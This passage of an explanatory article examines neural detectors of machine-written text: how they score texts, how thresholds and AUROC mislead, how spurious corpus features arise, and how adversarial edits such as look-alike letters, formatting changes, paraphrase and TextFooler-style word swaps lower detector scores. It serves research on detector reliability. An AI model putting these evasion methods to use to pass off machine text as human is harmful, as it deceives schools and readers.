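# Spurious features and adversarial manipulation in neural detectors of machine-written text

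## How a neural detector scores a text

A neural detector of machine-written text is a neural network that reads a text and returns a score for how likely it is that a machine wrote it. Its builders train it on texts known to be written by people or by language models, adjusting the network until its scores separate the two groups. Schools and universities run such detectors on student essays, and researchers have built others to catch fake product reviews, fake news and spam. The field often defines "machine-written" broadly. In their survey *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) count any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes an essay that a student drafted and a chatbot polished.

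A neural detector's score can depend on features that happened to accompany machine-written text in the training data, such as layout or topic. Someone who wants a machine-written text to pass as human can also change the score with small edits that preserve the meaning.

### From tokens to a verdict

A detector can be built on RoBERTa, a language model that Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RoBERTa*. Its developers hid a fraction of the words in about 160 gigabytes of English text and trained the network to fill the gaps from the words on either side, not to write new text. To make a detector, engineers fine-tune the network, which means they continue its training on texts labeled "human" or "machine".

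The software first cuts the essay into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Liu and colleagues built this vocabulary from bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, so that it can encode any input, and they dropped the cleaning step used in the network's predecessor, BERT. An attacker can therefore replace a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical but consists of different bytes, which changes the tokens for the surrounding word without a human reader noticing. The network accepts at most 512 tokens, which is enough for the essay, but a user with a long report must shorten it or score it in pieces.

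The tokens then go to the encoder, the main body of the network. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, the encoder represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through twelve layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using information from all the other tokens, before and after it. A special marker at the start of the text has its own list, and after the last layer the detector uses that list, *h*, as a summary of the whole essay.

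A small final layer reduces the summary to one number. In its simplest form it multiplies each entry of *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

This number is the logit. It can take any value, positive or negative, and a larger value means "more like the machine texts in training". (Some implementations output one number per label, and the difference between the two then plays the part of *z*.) The sigmoid function squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

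*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. Suppose the invented essay has a logit of 3.9, which gives a score of 0.98. In the last step, the detector compares this score with a threshold and flags the text as machine-written if the score is above it.

Fine-tuning adjusts all the network's weights to lower the average penalty over the training texts. The penalty is −log *p* for each machine text and −log(1 − *p*) for each human text, where *p* is the network's estimated probability that the text is machine-written. The label is the only information about authorship in the formula, so using any property that separates the two groups of texts will lower the penalty, whether or not it has anything to do with how a machine writes.

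In the pipeline above, a result such as "98% AI-generated" is a model score transformed to resemble a probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that such a percentage could equally be a percentile or an estimated share of machine-like sentences. An instructor will probably read it as the chance that the student used a chatbot. Even a score that matches the true frequencies in a collection of half human and half machine texts will mislead in a classroom where the mix is different.

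Probability-based detectors work without labeled training texts. They run the text through an existing language model and record how predictable each token was, given the tokens before it. Machine text tends to consist of tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so a very predictable text gets a high score. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual tokens with that of alternatives the model might have generated in the same places. Binoculars uses a pair of related language models, on the intuition, as *AEyeDE* (2026) describes it, that machine text also shows unusually high agreement across related models. Such detectors still need a threshold, and they can give human writing a high score too, since, as Schnell notes, people also write predictable prose, for instance in a second language or in a technical field with standard formulas.

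### The detectors of 2019

Current neural detectors date from the release of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and published in stages because it feared misuse. A few months later, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news articles. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the Grover detector distinguished machine-written news from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a generator is itself the best defense against the text it produces.

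OpenAI's own detector soon cast doubt on that. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The detector reached about 95% accuracy and outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since the generators, texts and training data all differed, but the RoBERTa method was the one others adopted. In their 2020 survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan treated it as the state of the art for tweets, reviews and news.

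The 95% figure was obtained under favorable conditions. For their comparison of sampling methods, Solaiman and colleagues tested on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts, each 510 tokens long, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached around 70 English words, and it depended heavily on how GPT-2 had sampled its words. OpenAI judged the figure too low for standalone use and recommended combining the detector with human judgment and with data about where a text came from.

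Both accuracies are out of date, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and detectors of this kind do worse on text from newer models. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, ran two older fine-tuned encoders, one of them a RoBERTa, on text from four small open models of 2024. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the two detectors caught 1.9% and 0.1% of the machine texts.

### Setting the threshold

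Careful evaluators now choose a threshold by collecting texts known to be written by people, scoring them all, and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share scores above it. With 10,000 human texts and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. The evaluators use machine texts only afterwards, to count how many score above the threshold.

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it wrongly flags as machine-written, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts it correctly flags. A "TPR of 0.80 at 1% FPR" means that a threshold that flags 1% of human texts also flags 80% of machine texts.

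Without this calibration, a detector can wrongly flag many human texts. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from a shared benchmark, RAID, for a threshold of 0.5, which seems a natural choice for a score between 0 and 1. At that threshold, the smaller RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 flagged 6.6% of human texts, and the larger one 2.9%. A RoBERTa detector for ChatGPT text flagged 15.8%, and still flagged 10.4% when the threshold rose to 0.95.

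Essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are useful for calibrating a detector because hardly anyone then had a chatbot to write them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from that period and reports very low false-positive rates for their "AI" label. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" label and less confident verdicts as well raised its rate roughly tenfold. The false-positive rate a school gets from a detector therefore depends on which outputs it acts on. A threshold also applies only to writing that resembles the calibration texts, so one tuned on university applicants' essays may produce quite different error rates on the essays of twelve-year-olds.

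### Why a good AUROC can hide a poor detector

Many papers summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%.

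Most of those rates are too high for anyone to use in practice. The range from 0% to 1% FPR is only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector's complete failure there barely lowers its AUROC. In an extreme hypothetical case, the most formulaic 5% of human essays score above every machine essay, and the other 95% score below every machine essay. A random machine essay then scores higher than a random human essay 95% of the time, which gives an excellent AUROC of 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of human essays has to fall among the scores of the formulaic ones, above every machine essay, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

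Measured cases show the same pattern, but less extremely. Perrone and Romano scored text that language models wrote directly and human text that the same models rewrote. RADAR, in the table, is a neural detector trained to withstand paraphrasing.

| Detector | AUROC, direct machine text | TPR at 1% FPR, direct | AUROC, rewritten human text | TPR at 1% FPR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.308 |
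| Binoculars | 0.983 | 0.935 | 0.666 | 0.151 |
| RADAR | 0.913 | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.122 |

On rewritten text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falls by about a tenth, and the share of texts it catches falls by two thirds. Whether a detector should flag a person's own essay after a chatbot has reworded it depends on the school's rules, but the gap between the two measures exists either way.

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task that caught under 20% of machine texts at 1% FPR. Across all their tests, AUROC tracked the TPR best at FPRs of 40% to 60%, which are too high for practical use. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on essays by American school students and got an AUROC of 0.904 but a TPR of only 0.301, even at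 a lenient 5% FPR. The test was hard because the essays the detector was not supposed to flag included student work that a language model had polished or rewritten. A detector's scores depend heavily on which texts are chosen for each class. When the task was only to separate untouched student essays from essays that a model wrote from the assignment alone, the RoBERTa detectors in the study scored 0.998 on both measures.

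An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, meaning the detector tends to rank texts in reverse order. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the AUROC of a simple probability-based detector fell from 0.949 to 0.068 after random replacements altered part of each machine text. The replacements were so improbable that the detector scored the machine texts as more human than the human ones.

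### A thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 written by machines and 900 by students. A detector with a TPR of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.01 would flag 80 of the machine essays, miss the other 20, and wrongly flag 9 of the student essays. About 90% of its 89 flags would be correct.

Now the people who handed in machine essays run them through an attack, and the TPR falls to 0.30. The detector flags 30 of the 100 machine essays. It still flags 9 of the 900 honest students, whose essays haven't changed, so 77% of the 39 flags are correct. The attack lets 50 more machine essays through. It also harms the 9 students, because almost one flag in four is now false and a flag is weaker evidence than before. The university could lower the threshold to catch more machine essays, but that would also produce more false flags. If a TPR of 0.80 now required an FPR of 0.10, the detector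 would flag 80 machine essays and 90 human ones, so most flags would be wrong.

A fall of this size is realistic. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, the average TPR of Binoculars over false-positive rates from 0% to 5% fell from 90.2% on clean text to 39.9% under random replacement. A detector's TPR can also fall this far without an attack. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT had a TPR of 81% at 1% FPR on news texts from the 2023 model Llama 2, but 2% on news texts from GPT-5-Chat. With a TPR of 2%, the university would get 2 correct flags and 9 false ones.

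How often a detector's flags are correct depends on the share of essays that are machine-written, as well as on the detector itself. Schnell considers 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If machines wrote 1% of the essays, the detector produces 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If machines wrote half the essays, 95% of its flags are correct.

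### Spurious features and adversarial examples

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data for some reason other than authorship. Suppose that every human text in a training collection came from a website that uses curly quotation marks, while the machine texts have straight ones. Quotation marks then predict the label perfectly, and a network may rely on them. Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut, and some call the property a nuisance feature. The shortcut works well on test texts from the same collection, but it labels a student's essay as machine-written if the student's word processor produces straight quotation marks.

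Some features that distinguish machine text do come from the generator. Many generators choose each token only from the most probable candidates, such as those that together carry 96% of the probability. Zellers and colleagues observe that human writers occasionally choose tokens outside that set. By their simple estimate, the chance that a 500-token human article stays entirely within it is 0.96^500, or about one in 700 million, whereas a machine article always does. Part of Grover's success probably rests on this difference, which changes with the generator's settings. A detector that relies on a genuine feature can therefore still fail on the next model, and from outside that failure looks much like one caused by a shortcut.

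An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change the classifier's answer but not a human reader's. Jawahar and colleagues cite an early case in which replacing letters with look-alikes cut the share of machine texts that the RoBERTa detector caught from 97.44% to 0.26%.

A spurious feature is a fault that the detector learned from its data, and it does harm even without an attacker, as when a student is flagged for using straight quotation marks. An adversarial example is a text deliberately made to fool a detector, which may have learned sensible features. For example, a paraphrase that disrupts a generator's statistical patterns is adversarial, even though those patterns were legitimate to measure.

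An attacker who finds out which spurious features a detector has learned can use them to manipulate its score. If quotation marks drive the score, for example, the attacker can easily change them without making the text worse. The more spurious features a detector relies on, the more ways there are to attack it. A successful attack shows only that the score responds to something the attacker changed. Finding out whether that response comes from an accident of the training data takes a separate experiment.

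### What the attacker can see

An attacker's success depends partly on their access to the detector. With no access, the attacker must edit the text without feedback. With black-box access, the attacker can submit texts and see either the verdict alone or the score. The score is much more useful because it shows whether an edit helped even if the verdict has not changed yet. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change anywhere in the input. OpenAI gave everyone white-box access to its 2019 detector by publishing it, and acknowledged that the release would help adversaries evade detection.

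Tufts and colleagues summarize earlier work in which attackers with black-box access used repeated queries to choose word substitutions that would evade DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT. The substitutions lowered its TPR to below 5% at an FPR of 40%, which means it flagged human texts more than eight times as often as the altered machine texts.

An attacker with only black-box access can still use a detector's outputs to train a substitute, attack the substitute with full access, and then try the altered text on the original detector. Success depends on transfer, the degree to which an attack works on a detector it was not built on. Perrone and Romano mention one system, GradEscape, that used such a substitute and evaded commercial detectors.

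### Four views

Researchers disagree about how much spurious features and attacks should worry people who rely on detectors. Some think detectors learn accidental patterns in their training data, so a high benchmark score partly reflects how the benchmark was built. Others are more pessimistic and think a determined attacker can push any detector's score across its threshold, however good the training data was. Many builders of detectors answer that broader training, together with adversarial training on texts altered to fool the detector, makes detectors robust enough to use. Other researchers would instead base the score on properties of a text that attacks leave unchanged.

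## The view that detectors learn accidents of their training data

Detectors keep reaching near-perfect scores in public contests, even though language models have improved. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, argue that the task should have become harder if the benchmarks measured how well a detector recognizes machine writing. They suspect that several benchmarks are easy because of how they were built. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) give the strongest version of this view in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, arguing that a successful detector has learned what the machine texts in its corpus look like, which should not be mistaken for knowledge of machine authorship.

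If detectors learn accidents of their training data, a detector should do much worse on texts from other collections, and two detectors trained on different collections should rely on different features.

### Why training favors easy cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates a shortcut with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the stars and moons swapped positions, because it had learned position instead of shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data showed which rule the designers wanted. All three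 rules would also score equally well on a test set with the same layout.

The same thing has happened in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's pneumonia rate.

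Detectors are trained to minimize a penalty called cross-entropy, and any property that separates human-written from machine-written text in the training data lowers it, even if that property is an accident of the data. Cross-entropy also tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps because the new data usually has the same systematic bias.

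A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, a "core" feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and a second feature did so 85% of the time, but the second feature's signal was 64 times as strong. Nonlinear networks relied on the stronger signal more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Linear models showed little of this bias.

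Neural detectors are deep and nonlinear, so the result should worry their builders. But it comes from artificial data and images. Applying it to prose requires the further assumption, which seems likely, that a line break, which can be a single token, is more available to a network than a style spread over the whole essay.

### A worked example

Suppose a training collection is half human and half machine text. A formatting cue, such as unbroken lines, matches the label in 99% of the texts, and a style cue, such as sentences of even length, matches it in 75%. The two cues are independent within each class.

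The evidence from each cue can be written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the text is machine-written. This is the same scale as the logit *z*:

formatting: ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60

style: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

Because the cues are independent and the classes are equal in size, the best possible classifier for this collection adds the two numbers, with a minus sign for any cue that points to a human author.

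| Text | Formatting | Style | Total | Machine probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine text | +4.60 | +1.10 | +5.7 | 99.7% |
| Machine text with its formatting changed | −4.60 | +1.10 | −3.50 | 3% |
| The same text, formatting ignored | 0 | +1.10 | +1.10 | 75% |
| Human text with machine-like formatting | +4.60 | −1.10 | +3.50 | 97% |

The machine text passes as human when only its formatting is changed and every word stays the same. The last row is more troubling for a school, because a student could get that result by pasting an essay into a web form that removes line breaks.

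The benchmark does not reveal the classifier's reliance on formatting, because its test texts come from the same collection as the training texts. The classifier labels 99% of them correctly. A classifier that ignored formatting would label only 75% correctly, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would reject it.

The example also shows why a network might hardly learn the style cue. With no information, the average penalty is 0.693. Using style alone lowers it to 0.562, and using formatting alone lowers it to 0.056. Using both lowers it only slightly further, to 0.051. Once the network relies on formatting, the reduction from learning style is only about 4% of what it would have been without formatting. Real cues overlap and real networks don't weigh evidence this neatly, but the same reasoning applies.

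### An earlier case in language data

Researchers had found this problem in another language task years before ChatGPT. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. For each original sentence, crowd workers had written one sentence that had to be true given the original, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A program receives the original and one of the new sentences, and has to name the relation between them.

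Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences alone. It identified the right relation for 67% of them without seeing the original sentence, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34%. On a more varied dataset, MultiNLI, it scored 52% to 54% against 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers had habitual ways of writing each kind of sentence. Many wrote false sentences by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", and true ones by replacing a word such as "dog" with "animal". They probably learned some of these habits from the example in their instructions, which contained similar changes.

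The team then retested three neural models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the items that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the other items may just be harder, but the gap suggests that the models' success depended partly on the workers' habits.

Deleting the examples that contain a cue can create a new cue. If a builder removes every false sentence containing "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead. Similarly, if a detector's builder deleted all human essays with curly quotation marks, any curly quotes left in the collection would indicate machine-written text.

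### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), connects this account of training to deliberate attacks. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and a feature *f* assigns a number to each input *x*. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging small change *δ* that the rules allow:

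E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

Ordinary training uses whatever is useful, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the fragile features while a human observer notices nothing.

To test whether fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photo imperceptibly until a trained network put it in a different class, and labeled the photo with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labeled as cats. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. The network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It was still right 43.7% of the time when they were chosen by a fixed rule, so that everything visible in a photo pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing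 would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photos. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained separately tend to learn similar fragile features.

The experiment only partly supports the accident view. Its fragile features were useful on new photos from the same collection, but it does not show whether they would be useful elsewhere. In a text detector, a fragile feature could be an accident of data collection or a real product of the generator. The explanation that training does not distinguish fragile features from sturdy ones also applies to detectors.

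Later work disputes how far the theory applies, even for images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the fragile features alone, using several methods, most of them without labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary photos, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are closer to shortcuts that happen to suit training with labels.

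Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data. They altered images to fool one network but not other copies trained in the same way. After routine changes such as cropping or a slight rotation, the network classified about 86% of these images correctly, compared with under 5% of standard adversarial images. Such examples appear to exploit flaws specific to one network's weights, and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for causes like this. An attack that fools one detector but not a retrained copy is therefore poor evidence that the detector learned anything spurious.

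### How accidents enter a corpus

Voznyuk and Grabovoy traced one such accident to the formatting of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. Several popular collections pair human-written arXiv abstracts with model-written ones. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the models returned each abstract as one unbroken block. In the M4 collection and its successor for the SemEval 2024 contest, every human abstract contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine abstracts do. For the contest data, the rule "a double space means a human wrote it" is right 99% of the time, so the cue in the worked example is realistic.

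Such accidents can persist when later projects reuse the data. Successive contests reused M4's human texts, and the 2025 release removed the difference in double spaces but not the one in line breaks, which appear in 90.6% of its human abstracts and 26.3% of its machine abstracts. In IDMGSP, an unrelated collection of scientific papers, 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do, so a detector that had learned from M4 to treat line breaks as a sign of human writing would have the rule backwards.

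Detectors may also learn to rely on text length. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) lists text lengths for 17 detection datasets. In HC3, a set of questions answered by people and by ChatGPT, the median machine answer is more than twice as long as the median human one (1,012 against 422). In DAGPap22, a set of scientific excerpts, the human texts are longer (1,126.5 against 680). But Voznyuk and Grabovoy found length to be a notable cue in only two of the ten scientific collections they studied.

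Dataset builders usually try to prevent topic differences between human and machine text by giving the language model the same question or title that the human writer had. The dataset can still be narrow. About 80% of HC3 comes from one forum where people ask for simple explanations, so it gives a detector few examples of other kinds of writing.

The wording of the prompts used to generate training data gets less attention. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides a prompt into the task, any extra instructions about tone or role, and the question. Dataset builders typically vary the question thousands of times and keep the rest fixed. If every machine answer came from a prompt that asked for a friendly tone, a detector could learn to flag friendliness, and a student could then evade detection by asking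 for a different tone.

Using few generators causes a similar confusion. A detector trained on a corpus with only ChatGPT's answers cannot distinguish ChatGPT's habits from those of language models in general. The same problem arises with decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, because a builder who keeps the provider's default settings collects text in only one sampling style. Solaiman and colleagues found that detection of GPT-2 text depended heavily on how the text was sampled, so sampling could matter for newer models too.

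Gritsai and colleagues tried to measure the quality of datasets. They replaced words with synonyms, or shuffled sentences, and recorded how far each edit moved a text's numerical representation in a language model. They reason that human and machine texts in a good dataset should move about equally far. They conclude that every dataset they analyzed fails at least one of their checks. This is probably too harsh, because the measures have no clear pass mark and a real difference in style could also make the two classes move by different amounts.

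Their detector results, measured in F1, are stronger evidence. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught. On DAGPap22, a fine-tuned neural detector reached an F1 of 0.968, while Binoculars reached 0.333. One would expect a gap that wide if the dataset contained an easy cue unrelated to predictability, although Binoculars also did worse than its developers had reported on kinds of text they had tested themselves.

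### Which features carry the decision

Pudasaini and colleagues looked for such cues inside trained classifiers. They described each text by 30 plainly defined features, such as the number of paragraphs, the variation in sentence length and how much the gzip program can compress the text. They trained four classical classifiers on these features. None of the four was neural, so the results apply to neural detectors only by analogy.

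The team used two contest corpora. PAN has 23,707 training texts, all essays, news or fiction, and COLING has 610,767 English ones from a dozen or more kinds of writing. On PAN, the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.973, good enough for second place in the contest. On COLING texts, the PAN-trained classifiers' F1 fell to between 0.67 and 0.77. Classifiers trained on COLING scored 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN, about the same as on COLING itself.

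The team used SHAP to explain the decisions. This method credits each feature with the average change in a prediction when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN, while the number of paragraphs and the compression ratio mattered most on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues infer that detectors learn a different rule from each corpus.

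The errors fit that reading. In a sample of 10,000 COLING texts, the best COLING classifier missed only 139 of 6,280 machine texts, but it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written. The flagged human texts had a median of one paragraph, the same as the machine texts, while the human texts it cleared had a median of 17. A student who answers in a single paragraph would therefore risk being wrongly flagged.

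These counts also show how F1 can overstate a detector's performance. They give an F1 of 0.81, but flagging all 10,000 texts would have scored 0.77. If the mix of texts was similar, the PAN-trained classifiers did no better on COLING than a rule that flags everything. The COLING feature ranking also comes from a classifier that barely worked on its own corpus.

The comparison between the two rankings has a further weakness, because the team probably computed part-of-speech variety differently for the two corpora. Human texts average 2.3 on this measure in PAN and 12.0 in COLING. The paper defines the measure as an entropy, and an entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 parts of speech, while English taggers use a few dozen. Part of the contrast between the rankings may come from this difference in computation.

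Pudasaini and colleagues also tested text from three models newer than either corpus. The best PAN classifier missed 23.3% of the texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 18.4% of the Gemini texts and about 3.5% of the others. These uneven results are consistent with detectors being tied to particular generators. However, the COLING classifier's low miss rates are weak evidence of accuracy, because it also flags so many human texts.

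### Adverbs, sentence length and punctuation

In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025) sorted test texts into groups by a single property, such as the share of adverbs, and compared a detector's F1 across the groups. Their main detector was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with 14 inputs describing the probability a language model assigned to each token. They trained it on M4 and tested it on abstracts from IDMGSP.

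F1 fell from 0.4 to 0 for human texts and from 0.6 to 0.3 for machine texts between groups of texts with different shares of adverbs. As average sentence length grew, F1 dropped to zero for human texts and became nearly perfect for machine texts, which suggests that the detector labeled almost all texts with long sentences as machine-written. In a separate test on school essays, the detector missed more machine texts as the writing became easier to read.

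This comparison does not show that adverbs fool detectors. The detector already performed poorly across all the IDMGSP abstracts, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of only 0.53. Abstracts with many adverbs may also differ from the rest in topic or length. Finally, F1 depends on the mix of human and machine texts in a group, and one range of noun frequency contained only machine texts.

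A RoBERTa model that Doughman and colleagues fine-tuned on M4's arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on that collection but 0.33 on IDMGSP. On an evenly split test, a detector would get 0.33 by giving every text the same label. SHAP ranked punctuation marks and whitespace among the model's most important features. In M4's arXiv abstracts, a double space almost always means a human author, and RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary preserves such spaces, so the model could have learned to rely on them. But Doughman and colleagues did not test whether changing the spacing would change the score. OpenAI's older GPT-2 detector, which was trained on varied web pages, fell only from 0.95 on GPT-2 text to 0.80 on IDMGSP.

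### Real signs of machine style

Defenders of trained detectors can reply that some differences between human and machine-written text are real. Voznyuk and Grabovoy partly agree. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, two sets of scientific abstracts, formatting features separate the two classes hardly better than guessing (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), yet a classifier that counts words is almost always right. The classes in these sets differ in average word length, which cleaning up the formatting cannot remove, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a true difference in style. The difference may still be specific to how one chatbot answers a few prompts.

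Pudasaini and colleagues report averages that allow a rough check across three corpora. The third, Ghostbuster, contains essays, stories and news. Each cell gives the human average, then the machine average.

| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 64.3 / 43.3 | 78.2 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 69.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
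| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.494 / 0.494 |
| Number of paragraphs | 26.4 / 17.9 | 7.1 / 3.8 | 12.6 / 9.1 |

In all three corpora, the machine texts are harder to read and their sentences are more even in length, so these look like good candidates for real signs of machine style. The share of distinct words is a poor candidate because the difference between human and machine texts reverses between PAN and COLING. But the number of paragraphs also differs in the same direction across the corpora, and Pudasaini and colleagues call it a formatting artifact. If corpus builders all collect human texts one way and machine texts another, an accidental difference will be as consistent as a real one.

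One transfer result also favors the defenders of detectors. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined their four PAN-trained classifiers, the combination had an average F1 of 0.95 on Ghostbuster, compared with 0.64 for the classifier that had done best on PAN. That would be hard to explain if the four had learned only the peculiarities of PAN.

Observation alone cannot settle the dispute, because the suspect properties occur together in collected texts. For example, single-paragraph answers also tend to be short, so a ranking such as SHAP's may attribute the influence of one property to the other. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that a cue in the data does not prove that any detector uses it. A detector's failure on a new corpus does not prove this either, since a change of generator can also cause such a failure.

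Researchers can test whether a detector relies on a property by changing only that property and checking whether the score changes, as they have now done with formatting. This test doesn't show whether the property is an accident of the training data. Sentences of similar length might affect the score because language models generally write that way, or because one corpus builder's prompt asked for them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining how the builder made the corpus.

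## The view that any detector score can be pushed across its threshold

Even a detector trained on data with no spurious correlations would still give each text a score. Anyone who can obtain that score can edit the text, check whether the score has fallen, and edit again. On this view, cleaner data changes which edits work, but a persistent attacker will still find some that do.

Two arguments support this view. One comes from experiments in which attackers search for changes to a text that lower a particular detector's score. The other is a mathematical limit on the accuracy of any detector when machine text is close enough to human text. A successful attack is not evidence that detection has reached that limit, because a text that evades one detector can still be easy for another to distinguish from human writing.

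### Searching for words that change the answer

The model case is TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for black-box access to a classifier's answer and its confidence. Given a text *X* and a classifier *F*, the attacker looks for an altered text *X*_adv that satisfies two conditions:

*F*(*X*_adv) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X*_adv, *X*) ≥ ε

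Sim is a separate network's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning, and ε is the minimum similarity that the attacker sets. Without this minimum, the task would be trivial, since replacing a positive review with a negative one also changes the classifier's output.

TextFooler starts by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes the word *w*, submits the rest, and records the loss of confidence in the original label *Y*:

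importance of *w* = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X* without *w*)

(If the deletion alone changes the answer, the formula also adds the gain in confidence for the new label.) The program works down the list from the most important word, skipping words such as "the". For each word, it collects near-synonyms of the same part of speech that keep the text above the similarity floor, and tries them on the classifier. If any change the answer, it keeps the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the original label and moves to the next word.

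This example uses an invented film review, "A slow film, but the acting is superb and the ending is touching", and invented scores from a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative.

| Text submitted | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| Original review | 0.91 |
| "superb" deleted | 0.62 |
| "touching" deleted | 0.78 |
| "slow" deleted | 0.95 |
| "superb" replaced by "excellent" | 0.88 |
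| "superb" replaced by "grand" | 0.64 |
| "grand" kept, "touching" replaced by "moving" | 0.57 |
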